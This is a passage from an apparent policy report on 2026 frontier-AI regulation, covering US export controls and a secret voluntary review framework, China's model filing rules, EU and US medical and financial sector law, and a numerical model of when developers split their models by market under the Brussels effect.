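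Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release GPT 5.6. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the report: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the June order bars mandatory licensing, a stronger claim than the text of section 3(c) supports.

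### The August framework and the exemption for open-weight models

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the review process. They produced a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to an index of government records described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

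According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems.

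The White House guidelines exempt US companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from government review. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported the exemption in the Wall Street Journal on 4 August and presented it as an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. He expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

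The exemption for open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can add a filter to a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An early check therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. Chinese open models are also outside the process, and an industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said a voluntary framework was never the right tool for them.

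In principle, a developer could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, since open-weight models are exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do this with their best models, because they would be giving away what they sell. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the exemption may help companies that already publish their weights catch up, but that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exemption may also end. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told industry they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

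The legal basis changed from one step to the next:

| Date (2026) | What the government did | Legal basis | Did the law require permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Ordered agencies to design a voluntary review | Executive order | No |
| 12 June | Restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Yes, for access by foreign nationals |
| 26 June | Freed Mythos 5 for listed organisations | The same export powers | Yes, for foreign nationals outside the listed organisations |
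| By 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None; a request | No |
| 30 June | Withdrew the remaining controls | The same export powers | No longer |
| Early July | Raised no further objection to GPT-5.6 | None; voluntary testing | No |
| Early August | Completed the framework | Executive order | No |

### Why companies comply with a voluntary process

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but the government could use export controls against it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards.

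The two cases in June made accepting a limited launch a fairly simple choice. OpenAI accepted one, describing it as the best route to wide availability within weeks, and had a full launch 13 days later. Anthropic's models went offline for 18 days, with roughly 90 minutes' warning, after customers had started to rely on them.

A developer that cooperates with the government can still be subject to the controls. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order still came three days after it. Developers therefore have reason to seek something close to explicit approval, even from officials who deny that they give any. A company may still release its model without a reply from officials, so the framework is de facto licensing only to the extent that companies are afraid to do so.

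### The arguments over discretion and secrecy

Critics object more to the process than to the idea of a government stopping a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* acknowledges that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, and calls for Congress to consider a temporary power to impose such restrictions. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set by statute.

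One of critics' main complaints about the present arrangement is that officials have very wide discretion. Nobody has published the criteria for imposing or lifting controls. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for those criteria, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard. The Center for American Progress fears political abuse because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. In its example, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

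The lack of any appeal makes this worse. Spencer Fane notes that the letter of 30 June offers no notice, hearing or appeal if Commerce reimposes the controls. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can order a model off the market only under a published law, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

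Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that attended the meetings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the government to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

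The case for the administration starts with the threat from Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's own account finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a criminal or a foreign intelligence service can get that ability from a public model, the harm may come within days, while ordinary rulemaking takes months or years. The Commerce Department needed only to send a letter, and Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application does. When a Republican member suggested examining the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

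Security agencies also know things that developers don't, such as which flaws foreign hackers are already using. Publishing a test built on that knowledge would help attackers and let developers train for the test. This is a good reason to classify the benchmark but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure, since a company could know who decides, how long the review lasts and how to object without learning any test questions. Likewise, an emergency power can let officials act quickly and still expire after a few weeks unless they justify it to a court.

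### China's filing system and draft export controls

China openly reviews a broad range of AI models before public release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the filing works as a licence, because officials test the model and the company waits for a filing number before launching. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed usually needs only a lighter registration.

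The Chinese and American reviews target different dangers. Chinese officials pay close attention to political content, and much of the testing checks which questions a model refuses to answer. The US framework is mainly about hacking. A developer could pass either review and learn little about its chances in the other, so the requirements add up for a developer subject to both.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect,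 according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The final controls would require licences.

The draft therefore uses a narrower idea of export than Lutnick's letter did. A Chinese developer could let a user in Paris send prompts to a model in Shanghai without an export licence, but might need one to install the model in a French data centre. This gives Chinese developers a reason to serve foreign customers from data centres in China, although US limits on chips and remote computing restrict their capacity to do so.

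### When another government asks for access

If the EU's AI Office demanded access to a US model to test it for cyber risk while an order like that of 12 June was in force, the developer would need a US licence before letting any of the office's staff in Brussels use the model, because they are foreign nationals. The simplest solution would be for Commerce to put the AI Office on a list of approved users, like the one for Mythos 5. The conflict has not yet arisen, because the US controls ended a month before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

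An export order can also cut off safety testing that a developer wants. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute's foreign staff continue.

The executive order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements during the review under the August framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A developer that has signed a strict nondisclosure agreement with the US government might have to choose between breaking it and refusing a request from the AI Office.

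A developer that has signed the EU's Code must send the AI Office a model report covering cyberattacks, but it can't lawfully include classified findings from the NSA's benchmark. It can obey both sets of rules by running its own tests and reporting the results. The AI Office might still know less about the danger than officials in Washington do.

China's rules could conflict with both EU and US rules. The AI Office could test a Chinese model through a programming interface without triggering China's draft export controls, but the developer might need Beijing's permission to put a copy on the office's servers. A US company launching a model in China would have to let Chinese officials test it, which an order like Lutnick's would forbid without a licence. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so this second conflict is hypothetical for them.

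## Sector rules that apply on top of the general laws

A frontier model can meet every general AI law, go through Washington's review, and still need permission for a particular use. Many sectoral rules are older than the models they now cover. Medical rules include true licences, while financial rules mostly apply to a developer through its customers' contracts.

### How a model comes under sector law

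Whether a product counts as a medical device in the EU and the United States depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker offers it for. A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms, but it can become one, with no change to the model, if its developer advertises it for diagnosing rashes. A disclaimer gives the developer only limited protection, because EU law also considers advertising and sales material.

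More often a customer chooses the use. Suppose a start-up uses a developer's model to build a tool for sorting emergency patients and sells it under its own name. The start-up is the manufacturer and must obtain any approval. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the AI Act, shows that the act similarly covers manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name. The developer keeps its duties for the general-purpose model but isn't responsible for the emergency tool.

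A developer can also sell its own product for a sector, such as a chatbot for hospitals. It must then meet that sector's duties for the product as well as the general duties for the model.

A customer that builds a product on a model is responsible for the product, but only the developer knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail. The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 tightened the rules on sharing this information. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk AI system will have to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information, technical access and help it will provide. The maximum fine for a breach is the same as for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that lets anyone download its weights may therefore need agreements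 with companies it doesn't know.

The rule is looser when a customer converts a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, to a high-risk use. The original provider must normally cooperate, but it can avoid that duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives providers a reason to forbid medical or lending uses in their terms, even if their help would make the customer's product safer.

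### Medical software in the EU and the United States

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or higher. Its maker can't sell it without a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national authority. The certificate works as a licence, although a private organisation usually issues it.

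An AI device that needs such a certificate is also a high-risk system under the AI Act, which adds requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight and robustness. A single assessment covers both sets of requirements.

The United States leaves more software outside device law altogether. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

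1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency will generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA does not define. The fourth condition is harder for a language model to meet, because it can cite medical literature but can't reliably show how it reached its answer.

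The exemption covers only software for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients. In practice the agency has been lenient. According to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, then-commissioner Marty Makary told companies that software "simply providing information" needed no FDA regulation unless they claimed it was medical grade.

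A company selling three versions of a treatment tool would face roughly these rules:

| Version | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests treatments to doctors and shows its sources | Certificate (licence) | Probably no permission needed |
| Reads scans for doctors | Certificate (licence) | FDA authorisation (licence) |
| Recommends treatments to patients | Certificate (licence) | Licence if the FDA treats it as a device |

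Some companies do seek FDA clearance. UpDoc received it in December 2025 for what the company describes as the first medical device software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods. A company that calls its product informational can reach patients sooner and with less evidence. Companies therefore have an incentive to make modest claims about their products, regardless of how patients use them.

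### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act sorts EU product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only when the EU writes them into the sector's own rules.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. A maker of industrial robots will deal mainly with one law, but the Commission must add AI requirements to it so that protection stays consistent with the AI Act. Medical devices stayed in Section A. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for them too.

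Products still in Section A get a smaller concession. The Commission must identify AI Act requirements that product law can replace because it already protects people at least as well, provided that overall protection does not fall. Many products are high-risk because of the AI Act's concept of a safety component, which the Omnibus also narrows. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

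| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product law together |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicate requirements can give way |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
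| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in Section A products; new AI requirements for machinery apply |

The delay could give manufacturers a reason to keep an old AI model in a device even when a safer one is available. If a manufacturer lawfully puts an AI device on the market before August 2028, it can keep selling that type of device without meeting the new high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one might well count as a significant change.

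### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's health product is an example of how sector rules can affect where a developer releases a product. ChatGPT Health lets users connect medical records and fitness apps so that the chatbot can explain a blood test or prepare them for an appointment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on 7 January, announced a waiting list for users outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The announcement gave no reason for excluding those countries.

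Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed the exclusion to local regulations that require additional compliance measures. A week later, Pye's *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed this. Neither report names a particular law.

The countries excluded from the ChatGPT Health launch all have strict data protection law and medical device law that covers software. The AI Act is an unlikely explanation for their exclusion, because Switzerland and the UK aren't in the EU and the act's high-risk rules for medical devices don't begin until 2028. In Lewis Silkin's *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026), Vaziri, a lawyer, describes a high bar for processing personal data in the UK and EU, along with possible device and AI Act duties. He does not think these make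 a launch impossible, and notes that ChatGPT Health "certainly isn't the first" such chatbot. OpenAI seems to have postponed compliance rather than run into a ban.

On 23 July OpenAI began the full launch, for US users only (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Notebookcheck reported that the feature was still blocked in the EU, Switzerland and the UK. At the start of December OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, still limited it to the United States, again without explanation. European law can't explain why Canadians and Indians, who could join the January waiting list, weren't included in the July launch. The product's connections to US hospital systems may be part of the reason.

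OpenAI's terms also show how a developer can limit its sector duties in its home country. The help page describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which bears directly on its intended purpose. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argues that the product is legally a medical device anyway and that the FDA is failing to regulate it. The argument has some merit because the product interprets a user's own test results, but it makes little practical difference while the FDA chooses not to act.

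HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Contractors take on HIPAA duties through a "business associate agreement", which OpenAI doesn't offer for its consumer health product. It directs clinics to ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians instead. ChatGPT for Clinicians started in the United States, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that a pilot elsewhere would be subject to local regulations.

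The European exclusion probably did little to reduce the use of chatbots for health advice, because Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT health questions. In January, the product they couldn't use had stronger privacy protection. OpenAI promised at the time to keep health data separate from other chats and not to train its models on health conversations. The US version is now less strict. ChatGPT can use connected data in any conversation if the user allows it, and the user's settings determine whether OpenAI may train on conversations that refer to that data. The synced records themselves are still excluded from training.

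### How financial rules reach AI suppliers

Banks answer to their supervisors for the technology they buy. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to control the risk from their technology suppliers. An AI model that a bank uses through a programming interface almost certainly falls within DORA's broad definition of a technology service.

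DORA works largely through banks' contracts with their technology suppliers. Each contract must state where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and must require the supplier to help after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the contract. A frontier developer that wants to sell to banks has to accept these terms or sell through a cloud company that will.

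A European bank that relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 would have needed its exit plan immediately when the US export order took the model offline. A contractual notice period could not have prevented that, but a tested plan for switching to another model would have limited the damage.

Under DORA, European financial supervisors can also oversee a supplier directly if they designate it as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Designation isn't a licence, but it lets the supervisors inspect a supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier ignores them, national authorities can as a last resort make banks suspend the service. Financial firms can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there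 within a year of designation. DORA could therefore affect where a developer places staff and legal entities, but it doesn't require the developer to train models in Europe.

Banks also follow model-risk rules, which supervisors wrote for tools such as credit-scoring formulas. In guidance issued in 2011, US bank supervisors expected a bank to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes, even if an outside vendor had built it. A frontier developer rarely reveals enough about its training for a bank to judge the design. The bank can test the model on its own cases instead, but it has to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model. The 2011 guidance dealt with numerical estimates, whereas British guidance from 2023 also covers models with qualitative output, so it fits language models better.

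The AI Act adds duties when a bank uses AI to score people's creditworthiness. A bank that adapts a general-purpose system for this becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that apply from December 2027. The act's equivalence clause lets the bank meet most of the requirement for a quality management system by following EU financial rules on internal governance. The bank still needs separate arrangements for managing the AI system's risks, monitoring it in use and reporting serious incidents.

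These rules give developers good commercial reasons to be reliable, secure and open to inspection. They give developers much less reason to test whether their models could assist with biological weapons, because few banks will ask about that when buying a system to summarise loan files.

### Whether sector rules make general rules unnecessary

Opponents of general AI laws often argue that existing regulators can handle AI because its harms depend on how people use it. They are largely right about ordinary errors. A medical regulator can judge how many missed cancers are too many, and a hospital would learn almost nothing about that from a test for cyberattack skills.

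The FDA is developing this kind of expertise. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes a proposal to set requirements according to a device's clinical importance and its autonomy. The agency would assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, starting with benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper isn't guidance. It contains 26 questions and, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, had drawn more than 500 comments by November.

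The same paper also shows the limits of regulating only the finished product. MedTech Dive reports that when a company builds a device on someone else's model, neither the company nor the FDA may know how that model works. The FDA has suggested a "master file", in which a model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer showing its recipe to the regulator but not to the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

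A master file would save a developer from answering the same questions for every device maker. But a developer with few medical customers might not bother to submit one, and the FDA could not require one under the scheme. General laws can fill part of this gap. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them.

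Sector regulators can do even less about dangers that don't belong to any one sector. A person can use a chatbot to plan a biological attack without going through a sector approval such as medical device certification. Internal use or theft of the weights can also cause harm before the developer has chosen a use for the model. General laws require safety frameworks and security measures that apply at that stage, when a bank supervisor or medical regulator usually has no product to examine.

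## How a developer decides where to release and how safe to be

Under these rules, a frontier developer must decide which markets to serve and how much safety work to do, and each decision affects the other. The developer may enter a strict market and raise the standard of the model it sells everywhere, or it may decide that the market isn't worth the effort. The following example uses invented numbers to work out when each happens.

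### A worked example

Let S be the set of markets that a developer serves, and s the safety level of its AI model. Each market brings in revenue R. Reaching safety level s costs a share c(s) of that revenue, for example because filters use computing power, or because customers leave when the model refuses harmless requests. Each market also has a filing cost F, which stands for the paperwork of registrations, reports and licence applications. A developer that sells one version everywhere earns:

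profit = the sum, over all markets in S, of R × (1 − c(s)) − F

That single version must meet the highest safety floor in S. The developer can also build separate versions, each meeting only its own market's floor, but every version after the first costs a fixed amount V. In this example, the developer gains nothing from exceeding the required floor, so it makes each version only as safe as required.

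| Market | Revenue (R) | Cost of meeting the floor | Filing cost (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 2 |
| B | 40 | 15% | 2 |
| C | 5 | 40% | 2 |

Suppose an extra version costs 12. If the developer serves only A, it keeps 95 of its revenue, pays 2 to file, and earns 93. If it sells one version in A and B, its combined revenue falls 15%, from 140 to 119, and it earns 115 after paying 4 to file. With separate versions for A and B, it keeps 95 in A and 34 in B, pays 4 to file and 12 for the second version, and earns 113. If it sells one version in all three markets, that version has to meet C's floor, and the developer earns 81.

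The developer therefore serves A and B with one version that meets B's floor. People in A get a safer model than their own law requires, and people in C get no model. A separate version for C would also lose money, because it would bring in 3 and cost 14.

C's government could change this by copying B's floor. The developer would then sell the same version in all three markets and earn 117.25. C could set its floor slightly higher than B's, up to a cost of about 16.5%, before the developer stopped selling there. A small country that wants a still higher floor would do better to persuade B to raise its own.

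### Changing one number at a time

Each row below changes a single number and leaves the rest as they were. C stays unserved throughout.

| Change | A only | A and B, one version | A and B, two versions | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 115 | 113 | One version at B's floor |
| An extra version costs 5 instead of 12 | 93 | 115 | 120 | Two versions |
| Filing in B costs 25 instead of 2 | 93 | 92 | 90 | A only |
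| B's floor costs 20% instead of 15% | 93 | 108 | 111 | Two versions |
| A's revenue is 200 instead of 100 | 188 | 200 | 208 | Two versions |

If an extra version costs only 5, the developer builds two versions, and people in A get the one that meets the weaker standard. The developer does this whenever an extra version costs less than 10, which is the cost of giving A's customers the stricter version (100 × the difference between 15% and 5%). This threshold grows with A's revenue. If A's market doubles, the threshold rises to 20, and a developer whose extra version costs between 10 and 20 switches from one version to two, even though no government has changed a rule.

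Filing costs affect only whether the developer enters a market, not whether it makes one version or two, because it files in both markets either way. Once filing in B costs more than 24, the developer leaves B and the safety of the version it sells in A drops back to A's floor, so B's strict standard no longer protects anyone.

Raising B's safety floor makes the model safer in both markets as long as the floor costs less than 17%. Between 17% and 65%, the developer builds two versions, so only people in B get the higher standard. Above 65%, the developer leaves B. Stricter safety requirements can therefore improve safety over a wide range of costs before they drive a developer out, whereas more paperwork makes staying more expensive without making the model safer.

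That conclusion depends on developers meeting the floor without supervision. In practice, a regulator may need reports and audits to find out whether they do. The case against paperwork is therefore strongest for duplicate filings.

A fee can also help keep unsafe models out if the developer's return depends on test results. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a licence with an entry fee, under which a company's test results limit the price it may charge. If the licence is well designed, a company with a compliant model can expect a profit, while a company with a non-compliant model stays away because it can't expect to recover the fee.

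Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. Combining several tests can break this condition. For example, a regulator might let a model answer at most 10% of dangerous chemistry requests and 10% of dangerous hacking requests. One model answers 16% of the chemistry requests and no hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a company that sends each request to one of the two at random answers 8% of each kind and passes. A licence designed to stop this will also reject an honest company whose single model answers 8% of each kind, because the regulator can't tell the two companies apart from the answers alone. It could if it were allowed to inspect their systems.

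### The Brussels effect

In the original example, the developer follows B's rule in A even though A doesn't require it. Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) described how the European Union exports its standards this way without needing other countries' cooperation. Researchers had already found a "California effect" within the United States, where companies that wanted to sell in California applied its strict consumer and environmental rules to everything they made.

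The Brussels effect is de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, and de jure when other governments adopt similar rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already meets the EU standard has a reason to lobby for the same standard at home, where it may face local competitors with lower costs.

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for the de facto effect, and each has a counterpart in the example:

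1. The strict market is large. B's revenue must be worth the cost of complying. An EU directive on recycling old cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars there, but it did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
2. Its authorities can enforce the rules. Otherwise the developer could sell A's version in B and ignore the floor.
3. It prefers strict rules. If B's floor were lower than A's, it would change nothing in A.
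4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move. Consumers rarely leave a country to buy a product under weaker rules, whereas capital moves easily.
5. The product is hard to divide between markets. This is the cost V.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said the fifth condition, non-divisibility, is the most useful for analysis because it explains why some companies follow one rule everywhere while others take advantage of weaker ones. A company can have economic reasons not to divide its product, as when Dow Chemical decided to meet EU chemicals law in all its production. The reasons can also be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which US authorities had cleared, the two American companies had to abandon the deal because they couldn't merge in one country and stay separate in another. DVDs, by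 contrast, are easy to divide, and film distributors used region codes to sell different versions in different places.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimated that the EU had at least 15% of the world AI market, which is probably too much for a large company to give up lightly. A developer can't avoid the AI Act by relocating, but enforcement is less certain because of doubts about the AI Office's staffing.

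The Act seems to have had little visible effect on smaller developers so far. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found just over 1,500 that mention the Act, or about 0.03%. The records that claim compliance mostly discuss who is responsible, and some pass responsibility to whoever uses the model. A developer can comply without mentioning the law, and most of these models are probably far from the frontier, so the figure is only weak evidence of how well the largest companies comply.

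### How easily a developer can split an AI model

Siegmann and Anderljung apply Bradford's theory to AI by asking whether a company will stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether it will sell the EU version elsewhere. They argue that much depends on how early in development the EU and non-EU versions have to diverge, a split they call "forking".

A company can cheaply make a separate version of a product for one region if the change comes after the main product is built. In 2019 Tesla limited its Autopilot driving software in Europe through an update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can likewise check where users connect from and show those in the EU a notice that they are talking to a chatbot. Changes needed earlier in development are more expensive. If a rule requires different training data, for example, the company may have to train a second model.

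*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later in the negotiations (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto Brussels effect was likely for some of these models, depending partly on whether the Act would cover them and whether compliance would require developers to split off an EU version early in development. The final Act covers them, but a developer can meet many of its safety duties, such as testing and protecting the weights, without training a separate European model.

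The likelihood of a Brussels effect also depends on the type of safety cost. In the worked example, the cost of safety grows with revenue, which is realistic for a filter that checks every answer or for human moderators. A company needs more moderators as it gains users, and Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 of them according to a 2021 report. A test for dangerous capabilities, however, costs roughly the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model.

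Suppose the extra safety work that B requires is a one-off set of tests costing 4, and keeping the model safe otherwise costs 5% of revenue in both markets. The developer now earns 125 from one version for both markets and 113 from two versions. Even if a second version were free, the developer would gain nothing by selling an untested one in A, because everyone who uses the model can benefit from the tests once they are paid for.

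This suggests that the EU's rules on testing and protecting model weights should spread most easily beyond the EU, because the developer does that work once for the whole company. Filters and refusals are more likely to vary by country, since they add expense or drive away customers as the number of users grows, and a company can switch them on by location. But tests don't make a model safer by themselves. If they reveal a danger and the developer adds a filter only in the EU, people elsewhere gain little.

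Bradford points out that when each jurisdiction is strictest on a different point, a company that can't divide its product may end up with a higher standard than any single regulator requires. But meeting all the strictest requirements makes a single version more expensive. Suppose A's 5% pays for one safeguard and B's 15% for a separate one. A version with both costs 20% and earns 108, less than the 113 from separate versions. The developer will combine the safeguards only if a second version costs more than 17.

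### Races to the top and to the bottom

So far the governments in the example have kept their rules fixed. In a race to the bottom, each government weakens its rules to attract business from the others. TRENDS Research calls this the "Delaware effect", after the US state whose business-friendly laws attract companies. In a race to the top, rules become stricter as markets become more connected. Bradford writes that some companies have moved to countries with weak environmental rules, but not in the large numbers many people feared.

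The type of race that occurs depends largely on what a company must move to escape a rule. Suppose B's floor applied only to models trained in B. The developer could train in A, sell A's version in both markets and earn 129 instead of 115. If moving the training costs less than 14, the developer gains from this regulatory arbitrage. B can remove the gain by applying its floor to every model offered to its users.

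Lancieri and colleagues add that a company can share its gains with the country that hosts it, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules weak. They cite Ireland, where the jobs and exports that technology companies brought encouraged the country to offer them low taxes and light regulation, while other EU members bore part of the cost. The jobs were well paid. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives. In the numerical example, the developer and its host have up to 14 to share, and people in B bear the added risk.

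Weak rules can also undo a Brussels effect when no company moves. If A abolishes its floor, the developer earns 118 with two versions and still earns 115 with one. It therefore splits its product, and people in A lose the protection they had been getting from B's law. The developer also splits its product whenever A's floor costs less than 3%. Even a low floor in A can matter, because it reduces what the developer saves by offering a weaker version there.

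Some companies may try to avoid even a rule based on users' location. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes moving a model between jurisdictions as trivial, and cites Yew and colleagues, who argue that companies will probably exploit the AI Act's geographical scope to serve EU customers without meeting its requirements. The problem is greater for open-weight models.

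A company can also threaten to leave. In the original example, leaving B would cost the developer 22, so the threat is a bluff. If filing in B cost 23, the developer would gain only 1 by staying, and a small new burden could drive it out. B's government usually can't see the developer's accounts, so it may give way to a bluff or ignore a genuine warning.

Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes of this contest between governments and companies. Different local rules can coexist if adapting products to them is cheap. If adapting is expensive but governments can resolve their differences, they may agree on common rules. If they can't agree, a Brussels effect can occur when companies value having a single version of their product and other governments don't insist on their own rules. If governments do insist, even at the expense of scale, the market fragments.

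For AI, they expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation, because governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. In the example, if A's government banned B's version, the developer could not earn 115 and would have to settle for 113 with two versions.

This prediction seems to contradict Siegmann and Anderljung's, but the two may apply to different kinds of rules. A government has little reason to stop a developer from testing its model more thoroughly than local law requires, so safety testing can spread. But governments use export controls to decide who gets a model, and China uses its rules on political content to decide what a model may say. A developer can't satisfy such demands by applying the strictest one everywhere.

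### What the example leaves out

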